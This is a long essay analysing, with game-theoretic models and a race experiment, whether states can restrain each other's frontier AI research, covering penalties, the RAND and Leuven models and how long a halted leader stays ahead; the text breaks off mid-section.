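# Can One State Reduce Another State's AI Research? Bounties, Enforcement and the Equilibrium Problem of International Restraint

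## What restraint between states means, and the games used to describe it

International restraint means that governments hold back frontier AI research that each of them could carry on. Frontier AI research aims to produce AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. Many who want restraint worry most about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, because its developers might lose control of it or the first state to have it might dominate the others. Governments can agree to restrain themselves, or one government can impose a unilateral ban, halting its own developers while no other state takes a matching step. However, a government's laws bind only the people and companies within its reach, and the research it fears may be going on elsewhere.

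Few states could do this research. Katzke and Futerman (2025) reasoned in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence project would need AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories on a scale that puts the United States and its allies in the strongest position, with China as a possible competitor. They made that assessment in December 2024, and American chip controls still target China in late 2026.

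No government appeared to have banned frontier research by early December 2026, and the closest measures were bills. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would prohibit superintelligence and pause the training of advanced systems, generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, until a new federal department has staff and safety rules. The Senate and House versions were still in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expected the incoming Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but thought divided government left the scope and timing of any law uncertain.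 A narrower British bill, described in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), would prohibit superintelligence and would monitor and restrict its precursors without halting frontier work as such. Alex Sobel, a member of parliament, introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that seldom becomes law. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for less than either bill, calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

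### Two states, two choices

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player. The table below shows a game in which two states, A and B, must each either pause their frontier research or race, and neither can bind the other by contract. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
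|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters. Each state's first choice is to race while the other pauses, its second is for both to pause, its third is for both to race, and its last is to pause while the other races.

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a player's best choice whatever the other does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

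Mutual racing is also the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If one state pauses while the other keeps racing, its payoff falls from 2 to 0. Mutual pausing is not an equilibrium, because either state gains 1 by switching to racing. The two outcomes in which only one state pauses are not equilibria either, because the pausing state would go from 0 to 2 by racing.

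Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), it is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each invited to confess against the other.

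Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to decide to race. A would race even if it were certain that B was going to pause, so better intelligence and warmer assurances would not change the outcome. Goodwill on one side would not change it either. Suppose A sincerely prefers a mutual pause to racing alone, so that its payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, while B's payoffs stay the same. B still races whatever A does. A can work this out, and it races too because it would get 0 by pausing and 2 by racing.

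Repeating the game can, in theory, make a mutual pause stable. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, pointed out in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that the reasoning changes when players expect to meet again with no fixed end. Each state can then pause as long as the other does, and race for ever after the first breach. With the numbers above, a state that breaches gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 every round, so it gains only if the chance of a further round is below one half. But the injured state has to notice the breach and be able to respond. If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, the other state might be unable to respond after losing a single round.

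### A penalty on both states, and a penalty on one

Now suppose a state that races faces an expected penalty, *f*, which is its average loss after allowing for the chance that it goes unpunished. From here on, the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order.

If both states face a penalty *f* for racing, racing alone brings 4 − *f* and racing together brings 2 − *f*. Mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium when 4 − *f* drops below 3, which requires a penalty above 1. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium until 2 − *f* drops below 0, which requires a penalty above 2. The first threshold is the 1 a state gains by cheating a rival that has paused, and the second is the 2 it loses by pausing against a rival that races. A penalty between 1 and 2 therefore removes the temptation to cheat but not the fear of being the only one to stop.

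With a penalty *f* between 1 and 2, the states are in a trust game, also called an assurance game or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A believes that B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* to A on average and racing is worth 2 + 2*q* − *f*, so A does better to pause when *q* is greater than 2 − *f*. A larger penalty therefore reduces the confidence A needs in order to pause, even if it is too small to rule out a race. A must be more than 80 per cent sure that B will pause when the penalty is 1.2, but only more than 20 per cent sure when it is 1.8.

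Suppose instead that only A enacts a ban, with an expected penalty of 2.5. Racing would then bring A 1.5 if B pauses and −0.5 if B races, so A pauses whatever B does. B's payoffs are unchanged. It still races, because it gets 4 by racing against a paused rival and 3 by joining the pause.

| Expected penalty on racing | Equilibrium | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both race | 2, 2 |
| 1.5 on both | Both pause, or both race | 3, 3 or 0.5, 0.5 |
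| 2.5 on both | Both pause | 3, 3 |
| 1.5 on A only | Both race | 0.5, 2 |
| 2.5 on A only | A pauses, B races | 0, 4 |
| 2.5 on A, 1.5 on B | Both pause | 3, 3 |

A's ban moves the payoffs from 2 for each state to 0 for A and 4 for B. This is the central problem of restraint between states. The ban works as domestic law, since A's developers stop, but it is counterproductive as policy towards B. It doubles B's payoff and removes B's reason to negotiate, because a mutual pause would now lower that payoff from 4 to 3. A's government could get back to 2 by repealing the ban, and it will face calls to do so for as long as B keeps racing. A weaker ban does no better. With a penalty of 1.5 on A alone, A's developers carry on and pay it.

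The table favors racing in one respect, because it gives A no credit for having one state race instead of two. If the main danger is an accident that would harm everyone, and fewer racers make one less likely, then pausing alone is worth more than 0 to A. If it is also worth more than a mutual race, A would be right to stop even if B never will. When both states rank a mutual race last, game theorists call the game chicken, and its equilibria are the outcomes in which one state stops and the other races. B therefore still races if A is the one that stops. A's loss from pausing also depends on how far ahead it was when it stopped, which the table leaves out because it covers only a single moment.

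As the last row shows, once A has stopped, it can make pausing the better choice for B by lowering B's payoff from racing alone by more than 1 or raising B's payoff from pausing by more than 1.

### Is racing really the dominant choice?

Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong game for superintelligence. They start from the assumptions that make a race look necessary, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this and put their own survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it finishes. A system strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If a government did keep control, it would hold so much power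 at home that a democracy might not survive winning. A state has to get past all three dangers to win, so racing alone is worth less than a mutual pause. In the table, the payoff for racing alone drops from 4 to below 3 even without a penalty, and the states are in a trust game, where their problem is that they can't check on each other.

This is a good argument against someone who holds those beliefs, which Katzke and Futerman say they assume without defending. A government that expects AI to bring gradual gains in industry and weaponry, with no sudden leap to dominance, can still rank racing alone first. So can one that trusts its engineers to keep control. Some governments might also prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause because they want what the research produces. Game theorists call that case deadlock, and it leaves nothing to negotiate about. The result depends on the ranking each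 government actually holds, and one government that puts racing alone first is enough to bring the dilemma back. Fuller models, including one from RAND and one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), examine when states race and when they stop.

### What a penalty needs in order to deter

The expected penalty comes from the economics of crime, which goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker began from the observation that legislators do not take obedience for granted, and that societies spend money on preventing offences and catching offenders. An offender who weighs costs against benefits will hold back if

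chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the offence.

If the gain is 1 and the chance of being caught is one in four, the penalty has to exceed 4 to deter the offender. This assumes the offender is indifferent to risk; a smaller penalty would deter a cautious one. Under this formula, a legislature can dismiss half its inspectors, double the fine and deter just as well. Doing so saves money, because detection is expensive and a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one.

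That trade-off does not hold between states. A domestic court can compel a defendant, but a penalty against a foreign state counts only to the extent that the enforcer can and would impose it. Heavier penalties are less credible because they usually hurt the enforcer too, so a milder penalty can deter more. Suppose the chance of detection is one half. If a trade measure would do the rival 4 units of harm, and the rival thinks it 90 per cent likely to follow detection, the expected harm is 1.8. If bombing would do 20 units of harm, but the rival thinks it only 5 per cent likely, the expected harm is 0.5.

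Any scheme against a foreign state needs detection, reach and a penalty that the enforcer would really impose. Detection means finding out about research that the other government may be hiding. Reach means being able to inflict a loss on someone beyond the authority of the enforcer's courts and police. Whether the enforcer would impose the penalty depends on whether doing so is still in its interest after the rival has defied the threat. These factors multiply, so a scheme with excellent detection but no reach has no effect.

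### Individuals, firms and governments

A penalty also needs a target, and the American bill treats people, entities and other states differently. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists up to 20 years in prison for persons and a "corporate death penalty" for entities. There is no penalty for other states. The bill would instead make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. This difference reflects the limits of American jurisdiction, since a federal court can imprison a researcher in California but not one in Beijing.

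The gain also differs by target. A researcher weighs salary and career against prison, and a firm weighs revenue. A government weighs its security, and it can protect researchers and firms by refusing extradition, raising pay or covering a company's losses. It can also hire a replacement for a researcher who leaves. A threat that would terrify an engineer may therefore barely affect the decisions of the state that employs him. Penalties on people and firms change a government's payoff only by making its research slower or more expensive. In the table, they succeed if they reduce B's payoff from 4 to below 3.

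A state can punish foreign firms that depend on something it controls. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that may not receive specified American goods without a licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that on 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and six other Southeast Asian firms. Megaspeed faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China. The listing punishes a company in a third country, and the Chinese government loses only the part of that supply that other routes cannot replace.

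The case also shows how long punishment can take to follow suspicion. Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed before the matter passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The listing came about a year later, after *The New York Times* had reported that American officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset. The department said that it had followed proper procedure. This was the pace even against a firm that depended on American chips, which is about as much reach as an enforcer can hope for abroad. Measures against a government itself, such as a tariff or a threat of attack, affect its payoffs directly, but a government is also the target best able to retaliate.

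## Two models of when states race and when they stop

The tables so far used invented payoffs. Two published models instead calculate payoffs from what a state gains by coming first, how much racing improves its chances, and how bad an accident would be. We can then ask how much two governments would have to fear an accident before they stopped racing.

### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation paper, models two identical countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. The first to develop it receives V₁. The other can still adopt what its rival has built, so it receives a smaller payoff,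 V₂. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

The table gives one country's average payoff, first in symbols and then for an example where V₁ = 10, V₂ = 2 and *x* = 1/4.

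| | Payoff | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | ½V₁ + ½V₂ | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)V₁ + *x*V₂ − *c* | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | ½V₁ + ½V₂ − *c* | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | *x*V₁ + (1 − *x*)V₂ − *c* | 3 | 1 |

With a shared cost of 1, these are the payoffs of the earlier pause-or-race table with 3 added to each, so the game is the same prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 3, accelerating alone is worth less than mutual restraint, and the countries are in a trust game. The dividing line comes from comparing the first two rows. A country gains by accelerating against a restrained rival when

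(½ − *x*)(V₁ − V₂) > *c*.

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by what winning adds. In the example, this product is 1/4 × 8 = 2.

However large *c* becomes, it cannot move the countries beyond a trust game. Once the rival has accelerated, a country suffers *c* whether it accelerates or not, so *c* does not affect which choice is better. In the example, accelerating would still be better by 2 even if *c* were a thousand. The fear of a catastrophe differs from a penalty in this respect, because a country can avoid a penalty by holding back. A penalty above 2 would therefore make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.

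That result depends on one accelerating country being as dangerous as two, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limits. If a second accelerating country added more than 2 to the shared cost, each country would rather hold back than join a rival that had already accelerated. The game would then be chicken if *c* were 1, and restraint would be dominant if *c* were 3.

Unlike an ordinary repeated game, this one ends when a country reaches AGI, so Abraham and colleagues give each round a probability *p* that nobody does. Suppose *c* is 1 and both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The country that accelerates first gets 7 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it arrives later, for an average of 7 − 2*p*. That is less than the 6 it gets from restraint when *p* is above one half. A round lasts as long as the rival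 needs to notice the breach and respond, so restraint holds if AGI is unlikely to arrive within that time. The model keeps *p* constant. If *p* fell as the technology matured, restraint that had held for years could fail as AGI drew near.

Countries also gain interim returns from products and military uses that fall short of AGI. When AGI is far off, these returns matter most, and restraint lasts if each round of mutual restraint yields higher returns than a round of mutual acceleration. Abraham and colleagues do not specify how large the returns are. Faster development would normally bring better products sooner, which favours acceleration. Restraint would yield more only if rushed systems failed often enough to lose customers or public support.

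In the model, neither country can stop developing AGI. A baseline country still develops it, at a pace assumed to add nothing to the shared cost. Both countries also have the same information and view of the danger. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may care more about building frontier models while China may care more about spreading their use, and they leave that difference for later work.

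### The Leuven model

Roussel and colleagues, most of them at KU Leuven in Belgium, included a choice to pause in their model and allowed an accident to be far worse than losing the race. Their May 2026 paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get −C. A winner that raced loses control 15 per cent of the time, and a winner that paused never does. They base the assumed 15 per cent on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least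 a 10 per cent chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control.

Two more quantities decide who wins. The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead over the laggard. The uncertainty, σ, reflects how far chance can override a lead. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

which is one half when the gap is zero. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1 the multiplier is about 4.5, so a state with an even chance raises it to about 82 per cent by racing alone, and its paused rival is left with 18 per cent.

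Suppose two states are evenly matched, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, and one of them pauses. If the other also pauses, its expected payoff is 0.5, because it has an even chance of a safe win. If it races, its expected payoff is 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), because it wins 81.8 per cent of the time and keeps control in 85 per cent of those wins. Pausing is better once C exceeds about 1.6.

If the rival races, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, because either state, if it wins, has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Pausing is worth 0.182 − 0.123C. A paused state wins less often, but its wins are safe, so the chance of a catastrophe falls from 15 to 12.3 per cent. That reduction outweighs the lower chance of winning only when C exceeds about 8.9.

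In general a state pauses alongside a paused rival when

C > W(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − P) / 0.15 − 1,

and pauses against a racing rival when

C > 0.85 W(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − P) / 0.15 − 1,

where P is that state's own chance of winning if both make the same choice. The next table applies these formulas to evenly matched states. Roussel and colleagues show their results as graphs, so the figures are calculations from the formulas in their appendix.

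| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Racing is the only equilibrium | Both racing and pausing are equilibria | Pausing is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

When W is 1, losing safely is worth 0, so a C of 1.6 means that a catastrophe is worse than losing by 1.6 times the difference between losing and winning. More uncertainty lowers both thresholds because sprinting then improves a state's chance of winning by less. At a σ of 0.2, a state that races alone raises its chance from 50 to only 68 per cent. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers the thresholds because a state then loses less by coming second.

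Roussel and colleagues call the three ranges Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Their fourth world, Subversion, arises only when there is a capability gap. With W at 1, σ at 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, the front-runner would win 88 per cent of contests when both states made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, whatever the other does. The front-runner has little need of extra speed, while racing against a paused front-runner raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

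With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the paper's formulas show that a moderate lead gives the widest range of C in which both states can only race, though the paper describes Preemption as dominant near parity. Racing is the only equilibrium up to a C of 1.6 at exact parity, but up to about 3.1 when the front-runner's chance is 79 per cent. This is because a state that is somewhat behind gains more by racing than an equal does, and a front-runner that is only somewhat ahead is not yet willing to pause alone. If the lead grows further, the front-runner becomes willing to pause alone, but a mutual pause gets even harder because the C needed to stop the laggard keeps rising, reaching about 3.6 in the Subversion example.

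### A pause that can still win

In the Subversion example, the front-runner pauses, its rival races, and the front-runner still wins 62 per cent of the time. Roussel and colleagues define a pause as a temporary halt to maximise safety, but the word is misleading because one of the two states always reaches superintelligence in their formulas, and a paused state can be the one that does. Their "pause" is closer to slow and perfectly safe development than to the prohibition that the American and British bills propose.

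The difference matters most for a state deciding whether to stop alone. Suppose a paused state did no research and so could not win. Against a racing rival with W at 1, stopping would be worth −0.15C, because the rival would win and might lose control. Racing would still be worth 0.425 − 0.15C. Racing is then better by 0.425 however terrible the catastrophe, so the upper threshold disappears, as in the RAND result. A paused state could still reduce the danger if its rival, with nobody close behind, slowed down and took more care. Neither model allows for this, because a racing state always takes the same risk in both.

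A mutual pause also becomes harder to sustain. If both states really stopped, neither would win and the world would stay as it is. Suppose each state values that outcome at 0.5, halfway between losing and winning, and that a state that cheats is sure to come first. Restraint then requires C to be above about 2.3, compared with 1.6 in the original version.

Another weakness is that a single number sets both how dangerous racing is and how much it speeds up development. When the assumed risk rises from 5 to 30 per cent, the threshold at parity for joining a mutual pause falls from about 2.9 to 0.6, while the threshold for pausing alone rises from about 5.2 to 21. A more dangerous race thus makes a state readier to join a mutual pause but much less willing to pause alone, because in the formula extra danger also means extra speed. The model cannot represent a case in which a government's engineers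 could halve safety work and gain hardly any time.

### Whose estimate of the danger counts

Governments act on what they believe about C. Suppose two evenly matched states, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, know that they disagree about C. If A puts C at 5 and B puts it at 1, B races whatever A does. A would pause if B did, but because B won't, A races too. If A instead puts C at 10, A pauses and B still races. While B's estimate stays at 1, a higher estimate by A can only change the result from a race to a unilateral halt.

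Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They point to the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and to the safety institutes that governments set up from late 2023. This evidence shows the direction of change but not where C stands relative to 1.6 or any other threshold, and a poll of Americans is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is more cautious. It grants that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing, and it does not predict a pause.

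### Which game are the states playing?

The first formal model of this race, developed by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, examined how much safety competing teams would sacrifice for speed but did not give them the option to stop. According to Roussel and colleagues, the 2016 paper found that teams cut more corners when they knew a great deal about each other's progress. The model also capped the harm from an accident at the value of winning. In the Leuven model, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, that cap would keep evenly matched states below the first threshold, and racing would be their only equilibrium. The later argument that stopping can be rational depends heavily on removing the cap.

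Supporters of racing usually stress the size of the prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in October 2025 that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. He cited Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In the Leuven model, these are claims that W is close to 1 and that the rival will race. They lead to a prisoner's dilemma only if C is also low, an assumption that supporters of racing seldom make explicit.

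Katzke and Futerman, who think the dangers of racing produce a trust game, give an example in which a state would still race. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Because building superintelligence is half as likely to lead to the worst outcome as holding back, the United States builds it. Restraint would become the better choice if the chance of China building it fell below 10 per cent.

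The assumption that defeat is as bad as extinction weakens Katzke and Futerman's case more than they acknowledge. If W is 1 and the two outcomes are equally bad, C is zero, and with σ at 0.1 the Leuven formulas make racing dominant at parity. Their case then depends on other dangers, namely a rival's attack on the project or the winner's own slide into tyranny. For evenly matched states, and with the speed advantage unchanged, these dangers and loss of control would together have to spoil about 39 per cent of victories before racing alone became worse than a mutual pause. Someone who takes all three dangers as seriously as Katzke and Futerman do could accept that figure, but it is much higher than the 15 per cent that Roussel and colleagues assume for loss of control.

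Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing raises the risk of nuclear instability and undermines research on making AI safe, and that winning may bring less than supporters of racing expect. They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest because cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, is a better way to keep a rival from dominance. Their argument depends on the claim that the dangers and the smaller gains from winning make racing a bad choice even for a state whose rival has stopped. Showing only that cooperation is better than a mutual race would not be enough, because that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each state still does better by racing.

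Some evidence suggests that leads do not last. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If a lead in superintelligence faded as quickly, W would be well below 1 and a mutual pause would be easier to sustain. But Aschenbrenner describes a sudden leap that a follower would have no time to match, and test scores of ordinary models cannot rule that out. A narrow gap also leaves the leader worse off if it pauses alone, because the follower has less ground to make up.

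In both games, a state that is sure its rival will race does best to race, unless C is high enough to make pausing dominant in the Leuven model. Two advisers who expect the rival to race can therefore disagree about which game applies and still both recommend racing. They would disagree about the remedy, because verification can be enough in a trust game, while a prisoner's dilemma played once requires someone to change the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this is possible when survival is at stake, because no realistic commitment between states would be large enough. If they are wrong that the race is a trust game but right about the payoffs, sanctions and payments will have little effect on a government that believes superintelligence will decide its survival.

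### What people did in a race experiment

Governments have never faced this choice, so the closest behavioural evidence comes from volunteers playing for small sums. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the 338 who remained after dropouts and exclusions. They played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

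A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could lose everything. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. The table shows average earnings, calculated from the paper's formulas, for players who make the same choice in every round. It also shows how often participants actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

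| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56.4% |

For players who never vary their choice, Unsafe is dominant at the lowest risk, and the payoffs at the two higher levels form a trust game. At 90 per cent, two players who always chose Safe would each have earned more than eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Part of the reason may be that mutual safety was harder to sustain than the table suggests. Once players could vary their moves, always choosing Safe was not an equilibrium, because a player who chose Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival would win by half a step at very little risk.

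Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants did not choose Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gamble did not predict how they raced. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that the first groups did not behave as their model predicted. That group chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was only narrowly statistically significant.

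In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This fits the idea that racing spreads by imitation, but the association was much weaker, and just short of significance, in a model that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was significant in one version of the main analysis and not in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction.

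The volunteers could not talk, sign an agreement or leave the race, and a setback hurt only the winner. In both formal models, an accident also harms the other state, so the experiment did not test whether a shared catastrophe would make rivals stop.

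## What happens when one country halts alone

Opponents of a one-sided halt usually claim that the country that stops will lose its lead, that the world will be no safer, and that the rival will speed up. Each claim needs its own evidence. A leader could lose its lead and still leave the world safer if it used the time to learn how to make later systems less dangerous. It could also lose its lead to a rival that continued at the same pace.

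### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower during the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge the leader developed.

Let G be the gap in capability between the two countries, *a* the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks by *a* + δG a month. Own research closes the same amount every month, but diffusion closes a share of whatever is left, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the gap was G₀ at the moment of the halt, the follower draws level after

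T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/*a*) months.

The formula follows because G + *a*/δ decays exponentially at rate δ, from G₀ + *a*/δ at the halt to *a*/δ when the gap reaches zero.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, and call the gap 100 units. It must have been advancing 100/6, or about 16.7, units a month to keep pace with the leader before the halt. If 3.4 of those units came from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion, diffusion supplied 80 per cent of its progress. The formula then gives a catch-up time of 12 months, as the table shows.

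| Months after the halt | Gap left | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

A follower that made all its progress through its own research would continue at 16.7 units a month and catch up in six months. A given lead therefore lasts longer during a halt if the follower has depended on the leader's discoveries.

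In Gan's main version, both countries' research also accelerates, because computing power grows and better AI helps with the work. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, and the follower again needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

However, the 12 months is an assumption, and Gan derived the 81 per cent from it. He took a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then calculated what share of a follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for both figures to be right. The simple formula gives 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the real share, and the catch-up time depends heavily on it. Gan also modelled followers that were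 still six months behind but relied less on diffusion. One that got 41 per cent of its progress that way caught up in 7.6 months, and one with no diffusion but as much computing power as the leader caught up in 4.4.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down keeps adding to the gap while the follower closes it. If the leader advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap moves towards

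(*v* − *a*) / δ.

As long as the leader moves faster than the follower's own research, the gap settles at a positive level and the follower never overtakes. In the example, that threshold is 3.4 units a month, about a fifth of the leader's former speed. If the leader slowed to half its former speed, the gap would shrink from 100 units towards 37 and level off there. If it slowed to two units a month, the leader would fall behind after about 18 months, unless it had already reached the end of the race.

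The threshold looks even lower when Gan expresses it in computing power. A leader at full speed devotes half its computing power to making its systems more capable. It can cut that share to about 0.86 per cent and stay ahead for good, because in the model quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. If it cuts the share to 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

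Staying ahead is a weak standard, though, because even a slowdown that never lets the follower pass shortens the time the leader could later stop without being overtaken. In the example, a leader that had settled at half speed could stop for less than seven months instead of 12. A leader at the 0.86 per cent threshold has almost no time left to react if its rival does better than expected.

### How large the American lead is

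The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It was the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed. Three months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as just a few months behind.

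The estimates depend partly on method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01, gives one figure for the gap when Kimi K3 was released and another based on the long-run trend. A single strong release can skew the first figure, while the second can hide a real change of pace. Both rely on models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one it has not released.

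If diffusion's share stays at 80 per cent, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of twice the lead. An eight-month lead would then allow a halt of about 16 months, and a three-month lead a halt of about six. The April and July estimates therefore support very different policies, even without accounting for uncertainty about the diffusion share.

A country can lead in computing power as well as in models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid squandering it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Gan's figures support the view that computing power matters. In Gan's model, the follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its computing power, so the follower slows down a lot once it has nothing left to copy.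 A follower with more computing power would slow down less. The United States can lengthen its lead by restricting chip exports or guarding its companies' secrets. In the model, a 10 per cent cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months to a 12-month catch-up time.

### Whether the world is any safer

Gan also calculates the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The danger comes from running powerful systems and from training stronger ones, and safety research reduces both. He assumes that one country developing at full speed would take 18 months to get from the first milestone to the last, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them as illustrations and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan treats 75 per cent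 as the upper end of a range.

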